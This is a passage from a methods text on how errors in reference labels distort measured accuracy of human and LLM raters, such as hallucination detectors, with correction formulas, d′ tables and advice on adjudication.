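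The automated labels were less accurate for longer answers. Valjakka and colleagues found that the three best judges disagreed with the human labeller on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. With the support prompt, much of the problem came from additional true statements. The researchers took 138 answers that two people had labelled correct and cut each one down to its core. GPT-5-mini wrongly faulted 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones.

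Many published tests of automatic hallucination detectors rely on automated labels. Valjakka and colleagues compared the labelling rules in several detector papers and found that they differ. With ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, an answer must score above 0.3 to count as correct in one paper and above 0.5 in another. For the table, the ROUGE-L cut-off was tuned to match the human labels and ended up between 0.03 and 0.07. A cut-off of 0.3 would have marked many more answers wrong. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that each detector result describes performance under its own labelling rule and is not general evidence that the detector can recognize false answers. They did not score any detectors, so their results don't show how much better labels would change a detector's score.

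The human labels have errors too. Two people labelled 300 of the answers independently and agreed on 271, or 90%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. If both made mistakes equally often and independently, each would have been wrong about 5% of the time. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa would show mistakes that they both made.

### Agreement on marked passages

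People agree less when they have to mark the errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, two groups of annotators marked errors in hotel summaries. They agreed poorly when the source descriptions were long, and even less when the descriptions were short. For the short descriptions, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.28 when any overlap counted and 0.11 when the type of error also had to match.

Experts examined 60 of the marks, 20 for each type of error, and found no real error in 32. This suggests that the low agreement didn't arise only because the two groups noticed different real errors. Annotators seem to have marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the source text. Only 24% of them passed two attention checks, although the researchers had chosen workers with good records, run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing.

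If marks like these became the reference labels for claims, e would be about 53%. The invented rater, who marks 45% of false claims and 1% of true ones, would appear to mark only 22% of the false ones, but a rater who also marked whatever was hard to find would score well. Professional annotators would presumably do better than these crowd workers, but the study shows that pilots and bonuses don't guarantee usable labels.

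### Which scoring rule is most exposed

An "any error" rule is the most sensitive to a labeller's mistake about a single claim. Suppose a labeller wrongly calls one true claim false in a sound answer that the rater approved without marking anything. Under this rule, the whole answer is then labelled incorrect, and the rater's correct approval counts as a miss. If the researcher scores individual claims instead, the hit rate only falls from 108/240 to 108/241.

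Labelling mistakes add up over long answers. If a labeller wrongly calls 1% of true claims false, the chance that a sound answer receives the wrong label is 10% at 10 claims and 33% at 40. The same arithmetic applies to a rater's stray marks. A tolerant threshold is safer against such mistakes, because the labeller would have to call a true claim a major error. But it depends heavily on the line between minor and major errors, about which experts often disagree. With weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, an error put in the wrong category counts 4 points too much or too little.

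Errors in the reference labels can still change d′ when answers are scored by claim. The table shows how two labelling habits affect the rater's d′ in the invented set of 200 answers, assuming the rater's marks are independent of the labeller's mistakes.

| Labeller's mistake | d′, strict threshold | d′, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 2.15 |
| Calls 1% of true claims false | 1.22 | 2.08 |
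| Calls 10% of false claims true | 1.23 | 1.99 |

True claims outnumber false ones by more than seven to one, so mislabelling 1% of the true claims adds 18 of them to the 240 false ones, an e of 7%. Mislabelling 24 false claims as true adds few claims to the 1,760 true ones, but the rater had marked about 11 of those 24. The false-alarm rate therefore rises from 1.1% to 1.7%, and at such low rates this changes z a lot. Claim scoring needs labels as careful as those for whole answers, and ten times as many.

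### Adjudication

The usual remedy for doubtful labels is adjudication, in which another expert settles the cases where two labellers disagree. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI asked its engineers to judge each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis, so that the analysis would influence them less. Disagreements then went to further review. In rating studies, the adjudicator should also not know what the raters decided.

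If researchers recheck only the labels that a rater disagrees with, they bias the result in the rater's favour. This is often tempting because those labels look suspicious. In the example with 200 labels and unrelated mistakes, the rater disagrees with 58 labels, and a perfect recheck of these corrects 25. Five wrong labels remain because the rater's verdicts match them. The observed d′ then rises from 1.20 to 2.01, above the real value of 1.81. Rechecking a random sample, or every label, avoids this bias.

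### Estimating the label error and recalculating

When researchers can't afford to check every label, they can draw a random subsample from each labelled group and have better-qualified people label it again, with more time and sources. The share of labels overturned in each group estimates e and g. The two formulas can then be solved for the real rates:

H = [(1 − g) × observed H − e × observed F] / (1 − e − g)

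F = [(1 − e) × observed F − g × observed H] / (1 − e − g)

With the observed rates of 0.58 and 0.16 and the right values of e and g, these formulas give 0.70 and 0.10. Estimates of e and g from a small subsample are rough. If experts overturn 10 of 50 "incorrect" labels and 5 of 50 "correct" ones, the 95% intervals are about 11% to 33% and about 4% to 21%. It is therefore better to recalculate for several plausible values of e and g than to report a single correction. The table does this for a study that observed an H of 0.70 and an F of 0.10.

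| Assumed e | Assumed g | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.07 | 2.12 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.53 |

The last row is barely plausible, and with e at 20% and g at 15% the formula gives a negative F. A rater that good would have rejected more of the incorrect outputs hidden in the "correct" group than the raters actually did. Either the assumed label error rates are too high, or the raters make the same errors as the labels.

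Recalculation doesn't solve the problem of mistakes shared by the test and the reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several correction methods and found that all of them performed poorly when the test and the reference made related mistakes. Latent class models, including those for essay graders, have the same weakness. In simulations from *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, models that ignored the relation between tests gave estimates that became more biased as the relation strengthened.

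Researchers can still calculate how far shared mistakes could move the result. Suppose a study has 100 outputs in each labelled group, observed rates of 0.70 and 0.10, and five wrong labels in each group. If the rater disagreed with all ten wrong labels, the real rates are 0.75 and 0.05 and d′ is 2.32. If the rater agreed with all ten, the real rates are 0.65 and 0.15 and d′ is 1.42. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the tightest possible bounds of this kind for medical tests. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does the reverse, starting with a diagnostic model's real accuracy and calculating the range of accuracies it could appear to have when a language model supplies the labels.

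The subsample can narrow the range if the raters have judged those outputs too. The researcher can then count how often the raters rejected the outputs whose labels the experts overturned, instead of assuming that the raters treated those outputs like any others. Better still, the labellers can have resources that the raters lack, such as more time, the original sources or a test that neither the raters nor the model has seen, so that the same misleading sentence is less likely to deceive both groups.
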